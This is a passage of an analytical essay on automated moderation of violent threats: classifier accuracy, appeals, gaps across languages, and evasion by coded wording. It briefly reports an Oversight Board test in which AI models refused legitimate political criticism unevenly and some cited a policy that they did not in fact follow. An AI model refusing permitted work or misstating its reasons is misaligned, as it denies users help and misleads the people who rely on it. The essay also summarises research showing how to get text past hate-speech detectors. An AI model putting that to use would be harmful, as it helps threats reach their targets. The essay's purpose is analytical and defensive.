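Ynetnews reports that the models' labels were about 79% accurate when people checked them. This is probably the share of flagged comments that checkers confirmed. It can hardly be the share of all 7.8 million comments that the models labelled correctly, because that would mean 1.6 million errors, and the models called only about 100,000 comments abusive. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* warns that classifier errors can create a false trend, which raises the question of whether they could have done so here.

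If 21% of the 9,400 comments flagged as threats were mislabelled, about 2,000 were not real threats. In the worst case for the campaigners, all 2,000 were from the later period, which would leave about 5,600 real threats in that period, or 10 per 10,000 comments. That is still 23% above the earlier rate. If the errors were instead spread evenly over all comments, the rate of real threats nearly doubled. So mislabelling alone probably can't explain the increase, unless the models were much less accurate on threats than on abuse in general.

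The return of political content is a more serious alternative explanation. Meta stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds and began recommending them at about the same time as it cut back its filters. This probably explains many of the extra comments. It may also explain part of the higher rate, because when Facebook shows a politician's posts to people who don't follow her, more of the replies will come from opponents.

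Bullying fits neither explanation well. It should have become more common per comment if hostile newcomers caused the surge, and also if weaker filters did, because Meta had scaled back its automatic enforcement against bullying too. Perhaps the old filters caught threats and slurs but had never caught much bullying, so turning them off would have made little difference to it.

Violent rhetoric was rising anyway. *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026) found that such rhetoric against leading US officials more than tripled between 2021 and 2025. But steady growth at that pace would add only about 15% from one half-year to the next, and the earlier period in *Safety Off* included a presidential election, when one might expect more threats. Deletion may also bias the comparison. If the researchers collected all the comments at once, Facebook and the commenters had six more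 months to delete the older ones, which would make the earlier period look calmer than it was.

A separate count supports the same conclusion but has a weaker baseline. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. The count covered comments from 1 January to 7 April 2025, so it included barely a week before Meta's announcement.

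Meta questioned the conclusions of *Safety Off*, saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. That may be true without contradicting the report, because a few thousand comments under politicians' posts would barely change a measure of all views on Facebook, and hateful conduct is a different category from threats. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, so some comments that would once have counted as hateful conduct no longer do. Meta could have answered the report better by giving the prevalence of violence and incitement in comments to politicians before and after the change, measured under the same rule.

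The report makes it likely that weaker moderation left more threats on Facebook, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of recommending political content. It also doesn't test demotion, because it counted comments whether or not anyone saw them. Missed threats can also cause harm without leading to an attack. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who received more abusive comments than anyone else in the report, gave threats to her life as one reason for leaving public life, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

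### Asking a second model

Raising the classifier's threshold reduces wrong demotions but lets more threats through. A platform can instead keep the threshold low and have a language model check each flagged post before demoting it.

The hypothetical classifier from the start flagged 200 posts, of which 80 were violations and 120 were innocent. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the violations and clears 80% of the innocent posts. The platform then demotes 72 violations and 24 innocent posts, and precision rises from 40% to 75%. However, the check also clears eight violations. At 4 units each, they total 32 units, so the check is worthwhile only if it clears more than 32 of the 120 innocent posts.

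A second model can easily catch the first model's wrong flags if the two make different mistakes. If both learned from the same reviewers, they may misread the same jokes and the same dialect, and the second model then adds little besides expense. A company should measure how often the second model clears innocent posts that the first one flagged. The second model's accuracy on ordinary posts will be much higher, so it is a poor guide to how many wrong demotions the model will prevent.

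Meta began testing language models for enforcement in early 2025 and reported that they were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It already used them to take posts out of review queues when they classified the posts as acceptable with high confidence. By the end of 2025, Meta planned to move to such models over the next few years, but the example it gave was celebrity impersonation, which is easier to define than a veiled threat. Cost may be a smaller obstacle than it was, because in the Bluesky study, open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were about as accurate as larger proprietary ones.

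Platforms need to test classifiers separately on political speech. The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. A model with this tendency might also rate a slogan against Khamenei as more dangerous than the same slogan against an American president, though writing a flyer is different from judging a post and the Board could not establish the cause of the gap. A platform can check by swapping the names in a few hundred posts and comparing the scores. It shouldn't rely on the model's stated reasons, because some models in the Board's test cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised other leaders without mentioning it.

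### Exempting news and condemnation

A simpler approach is to exempt whole categories of posts. For example, a platform could decide never to demote posts from recognised news outlets for suspected threats. This would protect the newspaper's report about Mill Road but not the neighbour's earlier post saying the same thing. It would also protect a partisan outlet's post that publishes the brother's address.

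An exemption based on what a post does would be fairer, but people can imitate the posts it protects. If a post escaped demotion whenever it condemned violence, someone could write "I'd never condone this, but here is his address". A safer method is to treat apparent condemnation as evidence rather than an automatic exemption, by calibrating scores separately for posts that quote a threat. If only 10% of such posts scoring 0.6 break the rule, their score becomes 0.1. Most posts that quote a threat then fall below the threshold, while the few with more worrying signals stay above it.

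The same correction could work for dialects, but the platform would have to guess which dialect someone writes in, and many users would resent that. If the reviewers also misread the dialect, the corrected scores would reproduce their mistakes.

Case-by-case exceptions are far too rare to help limit wrong demotions. When the public has an interest in seeing a post that breaks a rule, Meta sometimes leaves it up. It documented 44 such decisions between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians.

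### Sampling demoted posts

Meta already has a procedure it could apply to demotions. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes it, staff label a sample of the content the company has acted on. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The margin of error for a sample of n posts, where p is the share that really break the rule, is about

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 posts and p near one half, the margin of error is 5 percentage points either way. This is precise enough for demotions as a whole, but if one demoted post in 20 quotes a threat, the sample will contain about 20 such posts, and the margin for them is 22 points. To find out whether the classifier keeps demoting posts that quote threats in order to condemn violence, the platform has to sample posts that quote threats separately. Each extra group needs several hundred more labels, and posts in a dialect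 need reviewers who speak it.

The platform should also weight each wrong demotion by how many more people would have seen the post without it. Even if only five demotions in 100 are wrong, those five posts might be warnings that would each have reached half the town.

### Letting authors appeal

Sampling finds patterns of error but restores only the posts in the sample. Appeals can correct the rest if authors know their posts were demoted. EU law gives users a right to challenge demotions as well as removals through platforms' own appeal systems. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed this way. That doesn't imply that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, and many never appeal. A fall in appeals doesn't prove that accuracy has improved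 either, since Meta's appeals fell in early 2025 when it took action against fewer posts.

Users may find it hard to challenge a demotion outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears disputes with platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists removed posts, pages and groups, posts left up, and suspended accounts among the disputes the body accepted in the year to March 2026, but not demoted posts.

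Telling authors that a post was demoted makes evasion easier, but it can also teach the rule to people who broke it by accident. When Meta let users clear a first minor strike by completing a short course on its rules, nearly half of those who answered its survey said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

Speed is the harder problem, because a wrongly demoted post calling for calm can't help prevent an attack if its reach is restored two days afterwards. A platform could lift the demotion as soon as the author appeals and reimpose it only if a reviewer agrees with the classifier. This seems a reasonable default for accounts with no history of threats. But someone who posts a potential target's address may also have no such history, and could appeal and regain full reach until a reviewer opened the case.

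## Making the classifier work across languages

An author who appeals a wrong demotion needs a reviewer who can read the post. Platforms employ few reviewers for many languages, and the classifier is usually weaker in those languages too, because it learns from reviewers' decisions. In 2021, Facebook's users posted in more than 160 languages, but its reviewers covered only about 70 and its automated hate speech detection covered about 50, according to a Reuters investigation that TechCentral republished.

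### Why some languages get weaker classifiers

Researchers call a language *low-resource* if it lacks good, varied data for training models, however many people speak it. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied four such languages for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Kiswahili and Tamil have about 80 million speakers each.

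Making a classifier work across languages is difficult partly because of how people write online. If the murder had happened in a small town in Tunisia, the post about the suspect's brother might be in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, with some French mixed in. Few datasets contain such sentences. Tamil speakers also mix in English and often use Latin letters, but much of the available training text comes from government documents and classical literature. Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili popular with young adults, gains new words so quickly that a dataset soon goes out of date.

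Tools made for English cause further errors. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. Words in these languages change form more than English words do, and *Think Outside the Data* attributes serious moderation errors partly to standard text-cleaning methods that don't allow for this. In Kiswahili, for example, "nitakuua" means "I will kill you" and "tutamuua" means "we will kill him". A model that treats each word as a separate item could learn the first threat and miss the second.

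Reviewers have similar problems with dialects and local insults. A Tunisian moderator may have to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans do most of the moderation in Kiswahili, including for Tanzania. Former Quechua moderators told the CDT researchers that some harmful posts stayed up because the rules were in Spanish and had no equivalent for the words in the posts. One company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. If reviewers misread a dialect, their mistakes become training labels, as happened with African American English.

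User reports could make up for a weak classifier, but they are often scarcest in the languages it handles worst. In October 2021, Facebook's rules were unavailable in about half of the 110 or more languages its menus supported. Until 2020, a defect also kept the review system from detecting text, including death threats, that accompanied some reported photos and videos.

Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to deploy AI based on market size and the risks in the country. These criteria can conflict because labelling enough threats to train a classifier costs about as much for a language with five million speakers as for one with 500 million, but speakers of the smaller language bring in far less revenue.

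### When Facebook added its classifiers

A Facebook spokeswoman told Reuters that the company added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, but didn't add violence and incitement classifiers for either language until 2021. Facebook therefore seems to have had no violence classifier in Hindi when it tightened its ranking during India's 2019 election. A hate speech classifier is a poor substitute because it detects attacks on groups, and the post about the brother doesn't attack one.

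In an internal document, apparently from 2021, staff complained that a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" meant that the company never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in India. This is hard to reconcile with the dates the spokeswoman gave. They may have meant other kinds of classifier, or thought the existing ones too weak to count.

The gaps were larger in Ethiopia and Myanmar. In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, and no misinformation classifier for Burmese. In June of that year, staff found "significant gaps" in the data they used to detect abuse in the most dangerous countries, especially Ethiopia and Myanmar. In October 2021, Sissons and Isaac listed automated hate speech detection in Amharic, Oromo and Burmese, as well as Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. The list did not include Tigrinya, the main language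 of Tigray, where the war in Ethiopia had begun almost a year earlier.

Having a classifier for a language doesn't show that it works. That same month, an Ethiopian activist with more than 120,000 followers urged people in Amharic to rise up against their Tigrayan neighbours and "rid your forest of these thorns". Rest of World's *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (2021) reports that users shared the post nearly 900 times and that it stayed up for almost a day. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who reported the post to Facebook, said the company first told her that it broke no rule. A classifier would have to learn that "thorns" meant Tigrayans in that war, but if Facebook's first decision had been used as a training label, it would have taught the classifier that the post was acceptable.

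Facebook's staff considered getting around the language problem with *network-based models*, which detect suspicious patterns of behaviour among accounts rather than particular words. They thought these might help most in Ethiopia and Myanmar, but internal documents left it unclear whether the models worked for hate speech even in the United States. In 2021 Meta said it had not yet used this approach to disrupt networks in Ethiopia, though it did use content-neutral limits there.

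### Fourteen adverts in Amharic

Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* describes a test of whether Facebook could detect hate speech in Amharic. The campaign group and its partners chose 12 extreme examples that had appeared on Facebook, with equal numbers targeting Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Some called for killing or starving people, and none was hard to interpret. The investigators put each text on a plain background and submitted it as an advert, because Facebook checks adverts before publishing them. They set a future publication date so that they could delete the adverts before anyone saw them.

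Facebook approved all 12. Meta replied that it should not have approved them and that it had invested heavily in moderation in Ethiopia. A week later, the investigators submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well.

Even 14 adverts are informative when the result is so one-sided. If the system caught one in five such adverts, it would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all 14. However, the investigators took their examples from posts that had already appeared on Facebook, which excluded anything the classifier had blocked at upload. The system also had to read the words from an image, and there was no English version for comparison.

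The test shows that the Amharic technology Facebook had announced was not protecting its advertising system from open calls to kill. The problem was probably detection rather than the rules, because Facebook had already removed seven of the original 12 posts, most likely after people reported them. Global Witness argues that detection must be even worse for ordinary posts, because Facebook says it holds adverts to a stricter standard, but this doesn't follow, since the company might use different models for the two.

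### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021 a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket attacks on Israel and air strikes on Gaza. Meta later commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the violence. The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It also found that Meta had missed more violating content in Hebrew.

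Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems flagged far more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones before anyone reported them. The company had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because it had learned from reviewers who didn't know the dialect well. On peak days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold.

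Wrong removals also led to demotions, because the resulting strikes could push an author's later posts down in people's feeds without notice. A strike stayed unless the author appealed successfully.

BSR found no sign that Meta had intended to treat either group worse, and called the result unintentional bias. Some of the difference came from Meta's rules rather than its language coverage. Meta bans praise of organisations that the US government lists as terrorist, and one of them, Hamas, governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rule when discussing politics. BSR also had no figures for how common violations were in each language, so a higher rate of flags could have been partly justified, but that would not excuse the wrong removals.

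Meta launched a Hebrew classifier in response, but its ability to measure the classifier's accuracy is disputed. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that Meta scored the accuracy of moderation in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but had declared this "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. A former employee blamed a lack of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta said it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

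In an October 2024 letter, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups told Meta that its response to the review had been insufficient. The following month, Meta began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. The change should eventually improve the classifier too, because its training labels will come from people who understood the posts.

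### What equal treatment would mean

In this invented example, two languages each have 10,000 violating posts, and the platform starts with the same threshold for both:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 6,000 | 1,500 | 80% | 60% |
| Language B, same threshold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% | 15% |
| Language B, lower threshold | 4,000 | 8,000 | 33% | 40% |

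An equal threshold gives the targets of threats in language B a quarter of the protection, even though it sounds fair. Lowering B's threshold catches 2,500 more violating posts but also flags 6,500 more innocent ones. If a correct demotion gains 4 units and a wrong one loses 1, as in the earlier example, the change produces a net gain of 3,500 units. If a wrong demotion loses 2, it produces a net loss of 3,000.

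*Equal precision* would protect authors, but the platform would have to raise B's threshold to reach 80%, which would leave even more threats in place. To achieve *equal recall*, which would protect targets, the platform would have to lower B's threshold even further, and wrong flags would rise well above 8,000. No threshold gives B both the precision and the recall of A, because B's classifier is worse at distinguishing threats from other posts.

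Requiring equal precision also weakens enforcement in languages where violations are rare. If violations were a tenth as common in a third language, C, as in A, an equally good classifier would have a precision of only 29% in C. To match the precision in A, the platform would have to enforce its rules less in C.

*Equal exposure* means that violating posts get the same share of views in every language. This comes closest to the purpose of demotion, and a platform can work towards it by adding reviewers or limiting resharing as well as by adjusting thresholds. But the platform has to know how common violations are in each language. When Facebook's staff discussed measuring hate speech before Ethiopia's 2021 elections, an employee wrote that they couldn't measure it there because they lacked reviewers. Even with equal exposure, the same threat may do more harm in a country at war.

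The most defensible policy is probably to weigh mistakes the same way in every language, unless there is a crisis, and to spend more on the languages where people see the most threats. If scores are calibrated, weighing mistakes equally means using the same threshold in every language. In the example, the platform could have people check all 12,000 posts that B's lower threshold flags. The moderators in the CDT study had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, so one person working at that pace could finish in 12 to 17 days. Veiled threats deserve more time than that, but even three careful reviewers per post would be affordable for a large company. The review would keep most of B's 4,000 correct flags and remove most of the 8,000 wrong ones.

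The reviewers also have to know the place a post comes from. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, moderates Kiswahili posts according to their country of origin and relies mainly on human moderators. Users seem to like this approach, but the site has only three million of them.

### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

A large language model can classify posts in a language without labelled examples of threats, because it has learned from text in many languages. But its judgements can depend on the language and script. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, tested five models on about 4,500 posts, mostly in Urdu, including some in Latin letters or mixed with English. Each model classified the posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then classified its own English translations of them. Explicit threats counted as hateful.

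Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 15.9% of posts differently in English than in the original language, and Qwen-2.5, a small open model, did so for 31.6%. The share of posts labeled harmful in English but normal in the original ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen-2.5. These are shares of all posts, so the models could have missed a much larger share of the *harmful* posts. But the study compares each model's labels for the two versions rather than checking them against correct answers, so some of the harmful labels on the English versions may have been mistakes.

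A platform could classify both the original post and its translation, and send the post to a reviewer if either looks dangerous. This would catch some threats that the model misses in Urdu, but it would also flag more harmless posts. Earlier studies cited by Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that translation helps in some South Asian languages but works poorly when a post mixes languages, as many do.

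Local training data seems to help more. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested six models on Urdu written in Latin letters, before and after fine-tuning them on labelled posts with a method that takes little compute. Fine-tuning improved every model, and the best reached an F1 of 0.94. That score would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, where hateful posts are rare. *AfriHate* (2025) provides similar training data for 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. *AfriGuard* (2026) also covers African languages, but it concerns whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from spotting a threat in someone else's post.

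The most realistic test used ordinary tweets. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They measured how well publicly available classifiers ranked hateful tweets above others, using *average precision*. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.003, the share of tweets that were hateful. The best classifier for each language scored as follows:

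| Language | Average precision |
|---|---|
| French | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 |
| German | 0.12 |
| English | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.02 |

Scores were lowest for the non-European languages, but English scored lower than French despite having far more training data. The exact ranking isn't reliable, because each language's random sample contained only about 90 hateful tweets on average. GPT-5.1, tested without examples, found many of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a large number of other tweets.

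Even a weak classifier can help reviewers decide what to read. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, where roughly one tweet in 20 was hateful, compared with one in 350 overall. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what moderators could achieve by starting with tweets that had high scores and many early reactions. They used the number of moderators X reported for each language in 2023. These teams could have prevented a meaningful share of engagement with hateful tweets in English, French and German, but very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

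The Spanish and Portuguese classifiers were already among the best, so better models would not have helped much in those languages without more people to act on the scores. A large reduction required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the Arabic classifier was worse. The simulation combines tweets from 2022 with staffing from after Musk's takeover, so it doesn't describe either period exactly.

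Language models have probably narrowed the gap for companies that would otherwise have no classifier in a language. Newer models may do better than those in these studies, but someone needs to test them on randomly sampled posts, especially threats, in languages such as Amharic and Oromo.

### What companies disclose by language

The counts of moderators by language that X published under EU law are among the more useful disclosures, though they omitted Indonesian and Turkish. In 2021 Facebook declined to tell Reuters how many countries lacked a working hate speech classifier, or whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language. Meta publishes estimates of its mistakes only for whole platforms, even though it measures accuracy separately for several languages. It has also dropped BSR's proposal to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or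 Muslims, citing limited resources.

Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on sources like the CDT survey of 562 frequent social media users. In it, 58% of Tamil speakers said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 22% of Kiswahili speakers. The Kiswahili figure may be lower because moderation in that language is more accurate, or because there is hardly any. The second explanation is plausible, since about three quarters of the Kiswahili speakers were worried about hate speech.

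The most useful disclosure would be a list of the languages in which a platform has a working violence and incitement classifier, with the precision of its demotions in each. Users can find the gaps by trial and error even if a company withholds the list to avoid showing people which languages to use for threats. Some Quechua speakers told the CDT researchers that they already post in Quechua rather than Spanish because platforms often leave Quechua unmoderated.

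## Keeping up with deliberate evasion

Some people avoid a platform's classifier by posting in a language the platform doesn't moderate. People also respell words, use code words, or phrase a threat as a joke. They put the threat in an image or a song, or spread it over several posts so that a rumour, an address and a time never appear in the same post. Some move to private messages, which can't be demoted because they aren't ranked in a feed.

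Anyone who disguises a call to gather still needs the intended crowd to understand it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) rewrote 20 false claims about COVID-19 with more and more altered words. As the alterations increased, seven language models generally recognised fewer of the claims as misinformation, but they also recovered fewer of the original words. The models stood in for human readers, who may have knowledge that the models lack. Fillies and colleagues expect people with a lot of shared background to understand more heavily altered posts. Everyone in a small-town group might easily understand a post that would baffle strangers.

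### Threats that were always indirect

Much of what gets past a classifier was never meant to evade it. The post about the suspect's brother contains no altered words, and its author may never have thought about a filter. Incitement often works by implication, which also lets the speaker deny having meant it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) makes a similar point about hate speech, where sarcasm and metaphor can convey malice without any abusive words. A program that restores normal spelling can reveal a disguised threat, but it can't help with the post about the brother, which has no disguised wording to undo.

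At Meta, specialised teams judge veiled threats, and only after someone has escalated the post. According to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), its ordinary reviewers decide only on direct threats, though they can pass suspicious posts on. This is sensible, since few reviewers could know the local background. But if the ordinary reviewers' decisions also serve as training labels, many veiled threats are probably labelled harmless.

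The specialists make mistakes too. In the Peruvian case, a post showed a photograph of a human rights defender, altered so that blood ran down the face, with a caption accusing organisations like the defender's of encouraging violent protests. Meta left it up, and the Oversight Board overturned the decision in May 2025. The Board also disagreed when Meta found no threat in a video aimed at ethnic Serbs in the Croatian town of Knin. It thought Meta had been too strict in two other cases, one about a post on drawing a sword against people who insult the prophet (Meta's *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs*, 2023) and one about a clip announcing a rap track (the Oversight Board's *UK Drill Music*, 2022). The Board picks hard cases, so these four can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that a platform can't fix the problem just by being stricter.

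### Functional tests

Developers usually test a classifier on posts from the same collection as its training data, where it can do well by learning which words tend to appear in violating posts. A *functional test* checks one ability at a time, with short sentences written for the purpose. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for English hate speech. Some alter the spelling of a hateful sentence, and others keep most of its words but change its meaning, for example by quoting it to condemn it.

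In the HateCheck tests, Google's classifier Perspective recognised 98.6% of plain expressions of hatred, but only 68 to 89% of hateful sentences with altered spelling, depending on the type of alteration. It also wrongly flagged 84% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. Making Perspective more sensitive to disguised slurs could easily have increased those false positives. HateCheck left out humour and anything that depends on context, so it could not test for a threat like the one against the brother.

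Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*. They trained a model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and tested it on all ten. In Arabic it recognised 86% of hateful sentences with accepted alternative spellings, but only 61% of those in Arabizi, the chat spelling in Latin letters. A classifier can therefore miss hateful sentences because of their spelling, even when the writer isn't trying to evade it.

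### Coded language and machine-written hate

Extremist forums develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether particular words belonged to the vocabulary of two such forums. The best model's F1 was 0.64 for the white supremacist forum and 0.80 for the misogynistic one. A model correctly defined 45% of the misogynistic forum's terms without examples and 90% when given ten posts using each term. The study did not measure recall on the same messages with and without code words, so it can't show how much the code words reduce recall.

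Su and colleagues did make that kind of comparison. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, used a language model to turn 4,745 hateful posts into arguments that never state their conclusion. One sentence might say that groups who increase crime harm a community, and the next that a certain group increases crime in the town, leaving readers to conclude that the group should be expelled. A second version replaces the group's name with a coded reference. A third reads like an ordinary social media post, with disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows the percentage that systems flagged as hateful:

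| | Original post | Argument | Coded group | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Part of this drop comes from the test itself. Three people checked a sample and confirmed hostility in 85% of the arguments but only 64% of the insinuating posts. Even if every insinuating post the systems flagged was among that 64%, they would have found only a third of the hostile ones on average.

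Su and colleagues also found that one small model's recall on the insinuating posts rose from 23% to 92% when they supplied the unstated premise. But the premise expresses the hostility openly, which makes the gain less encouraging. The main results omit harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The omission matters because recall was lowest on politics and social class, where a hostile argument can look much like a legitimate one. Many of these posts would not break rules on incitement anyway.

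Text written by a language model is not necessarily harder to catch. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4. But the paper's other figures imply that Perspective caught about 94% of the hateful texts from GPT-3.5 and 98% of those from GPT-4. Its F1 score fell because GPT-4's harmless texts contained a lot of swearing, and Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of them.

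Deliberate alteration was much more effective. In the same study, the best automated method got about 97% of hateful texts past the detectors that had originally caught them. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main findings, though success rates averaged about six percentage points lower on a fresh sample. OpenAI's newer filter was slightly more robust than its predecessor. Some alterations also removed the hateful message, as in four of the ten paraphrases from one method that Becker and colleagues read.

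### How measured threats can fall while real ones don't

Enforcement changes how people write, especially when they can see it working. Roblox, a gaming platform, masks forbidden words in its chat, and *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents users adapting their language to get around the filter. Users learn less from a demotion, but they can still guess why a post was demoted when their audience shrinks.

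Suppose people post 1,000 threats a month and the classifier catches 80% of them. Six months later they still post 1,000, but 400 use new wording, and the classifier catches only 20% of those. It now flags 560 threats, 480 in the old wording and 80 in the new. A company that counted flags would report a 30% fall in threats, although people were posting as many as before. If it then retrained the classifier on the flagged posts, only 14% of the new examples would use the new wording, compared with 40% of real threats.

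Language also changes without any enforcement. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. This effect is hard to measure, as *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) inadvertently shows. It tested 20 models on Reddit posts, and GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. But the share of hateful posts in the sample seems to have fallen too, from about half to about 30%, judging by the scores of a small model that apparently labelled everything harmless. If so, GPT-4o found about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, and its F1 fell mostly because they made up a smaller share of the 2022 sample.

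Their second experiment avoids this problem. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word or an old word used in a new sense, keeping the meaning of the sentence the same. GPT-4o classified the two versions differently in 9.4% of the pairs. Scores on HateCheck and three other fixed tests did not predict which models would do well in either experiment, so a company can't rely on an old test to find out whether its classifier is out of date.

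### Noticing the change

A random sample of posts includes threats that the classifier missed, but it has to be very large to estimate recall precisely. If one post in 1,000 is a threat, 10,000 posts contain about ten threats. An estimate of recall from ten threats has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 80% from 56%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 400 threats, or about 400,000 posts.

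A prevalence estimate counts veiled threats only if the people who label the sample recognise them. Meta publishes an estimate for violence and incitement, but if ordinary reviewers label the sample under their usual instructions, it will leave out most veiled threats. In the Peruvian case, the Board asked Meta to assess its accuracy on veiled threats every year. Meta replied that this would be "challenging" because each judgement depends on regional or historical context. The difficulty is real, but it also means that Meta may not know how many veiled threats it misses.

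User reports are quicker. If users increasingly report threats in posts that the classifier scored low, its training data may be out of date. The platform can have people read those posts first and use random samples to estimate how large the problem is. But nobody will report a threat in a group whose members all approve of it.

Local experts can explain what the new words mean. In the study of extremist forums, a program selected 3,050 candidate words per forum based on how their use spread among members over time. Sociologists who specialised in these groups then read ten posts for each word and confirmed 1,401 terms on one forum and 399 on the other. A platform could do the same in regions at risk. Meta already relies on outside partners to tell it when a post might lead to violence.

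### What each defence costs

Frequent retraining helps with new vocabulary, but code words are often ordinary words. Suppose people in the town start calling the planned beating a "visit". If 500 posts a day contain the word and five of them mean the beating, a classifier that learns to flag it will wrongly demote 99 posts for every threat it catches. de Kock and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they showed models how a word was used on a forum, which raised recall but lowered precision. Further training on the forums' own posts worked better, raising a classifier's F1 score for judging how radical a text was by up to 5.2 points.

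Developers can also train classifiers on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions. In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' tests, three models with more of this training did no better on the Reddit posts than one with less. Such examples may not resemble what people normally write.

Context can reveal what a post leaves out. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tested a moderating model that used the outputs of other models representing the targeted communities. This caught more hateful posts without wrongly flagging more harmless ones, and the average of its accuracy on hateful posts and its accuracy on harmless posts reached 86%. If the two were equal, the system would still wrongly flag 14% of harmless posts, far too many for ordinary traffic. Reading the whole thread would also help with threats split across several posts,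 but could demote a neighbour's reply defending the brother.

Network signals and account history are hard to evade by rewording. But authors can unfairly lose readers because other members of the town's group broke the rules, or because of a mistaken strike on their own account. New accounts also have no history to check. It seems safer to use these signals to decide which doubtful posts a reviewer reads first than to demote everything an account posts.

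Threats in images require a model that reads the picture and the caption together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on hateful memes. One small open model had a precision of about 70% but missed about two thirds of the hateful memes. Lowering its threshold would catch more, but would probably also demote news photographs with angry captions. Audio may need attention more urgently. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed TikTok videos that used far-right songs and found that few disappeared, even when the lyrics were about killing immigrants and used no coded language.

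Content-neutral limits work regardless of a post's wording, but they also slow harmless posts. For veiled threats, the best use of all these signals is probably to send a post quickly to someone who knows the place, and to demote it only mildly, if at all, until that person reviews it.

### Whether publishing the rules helps evaders

Platforms argue that people who know how demotion works will word their posts to avoid it, and Facebook gave this reason for withholding details in 2021. The argument is convincing for lists of code words and exact thresholds. If members of the town's group knew that the classifier had learned to flag "visit", they could pick another word within minutes.

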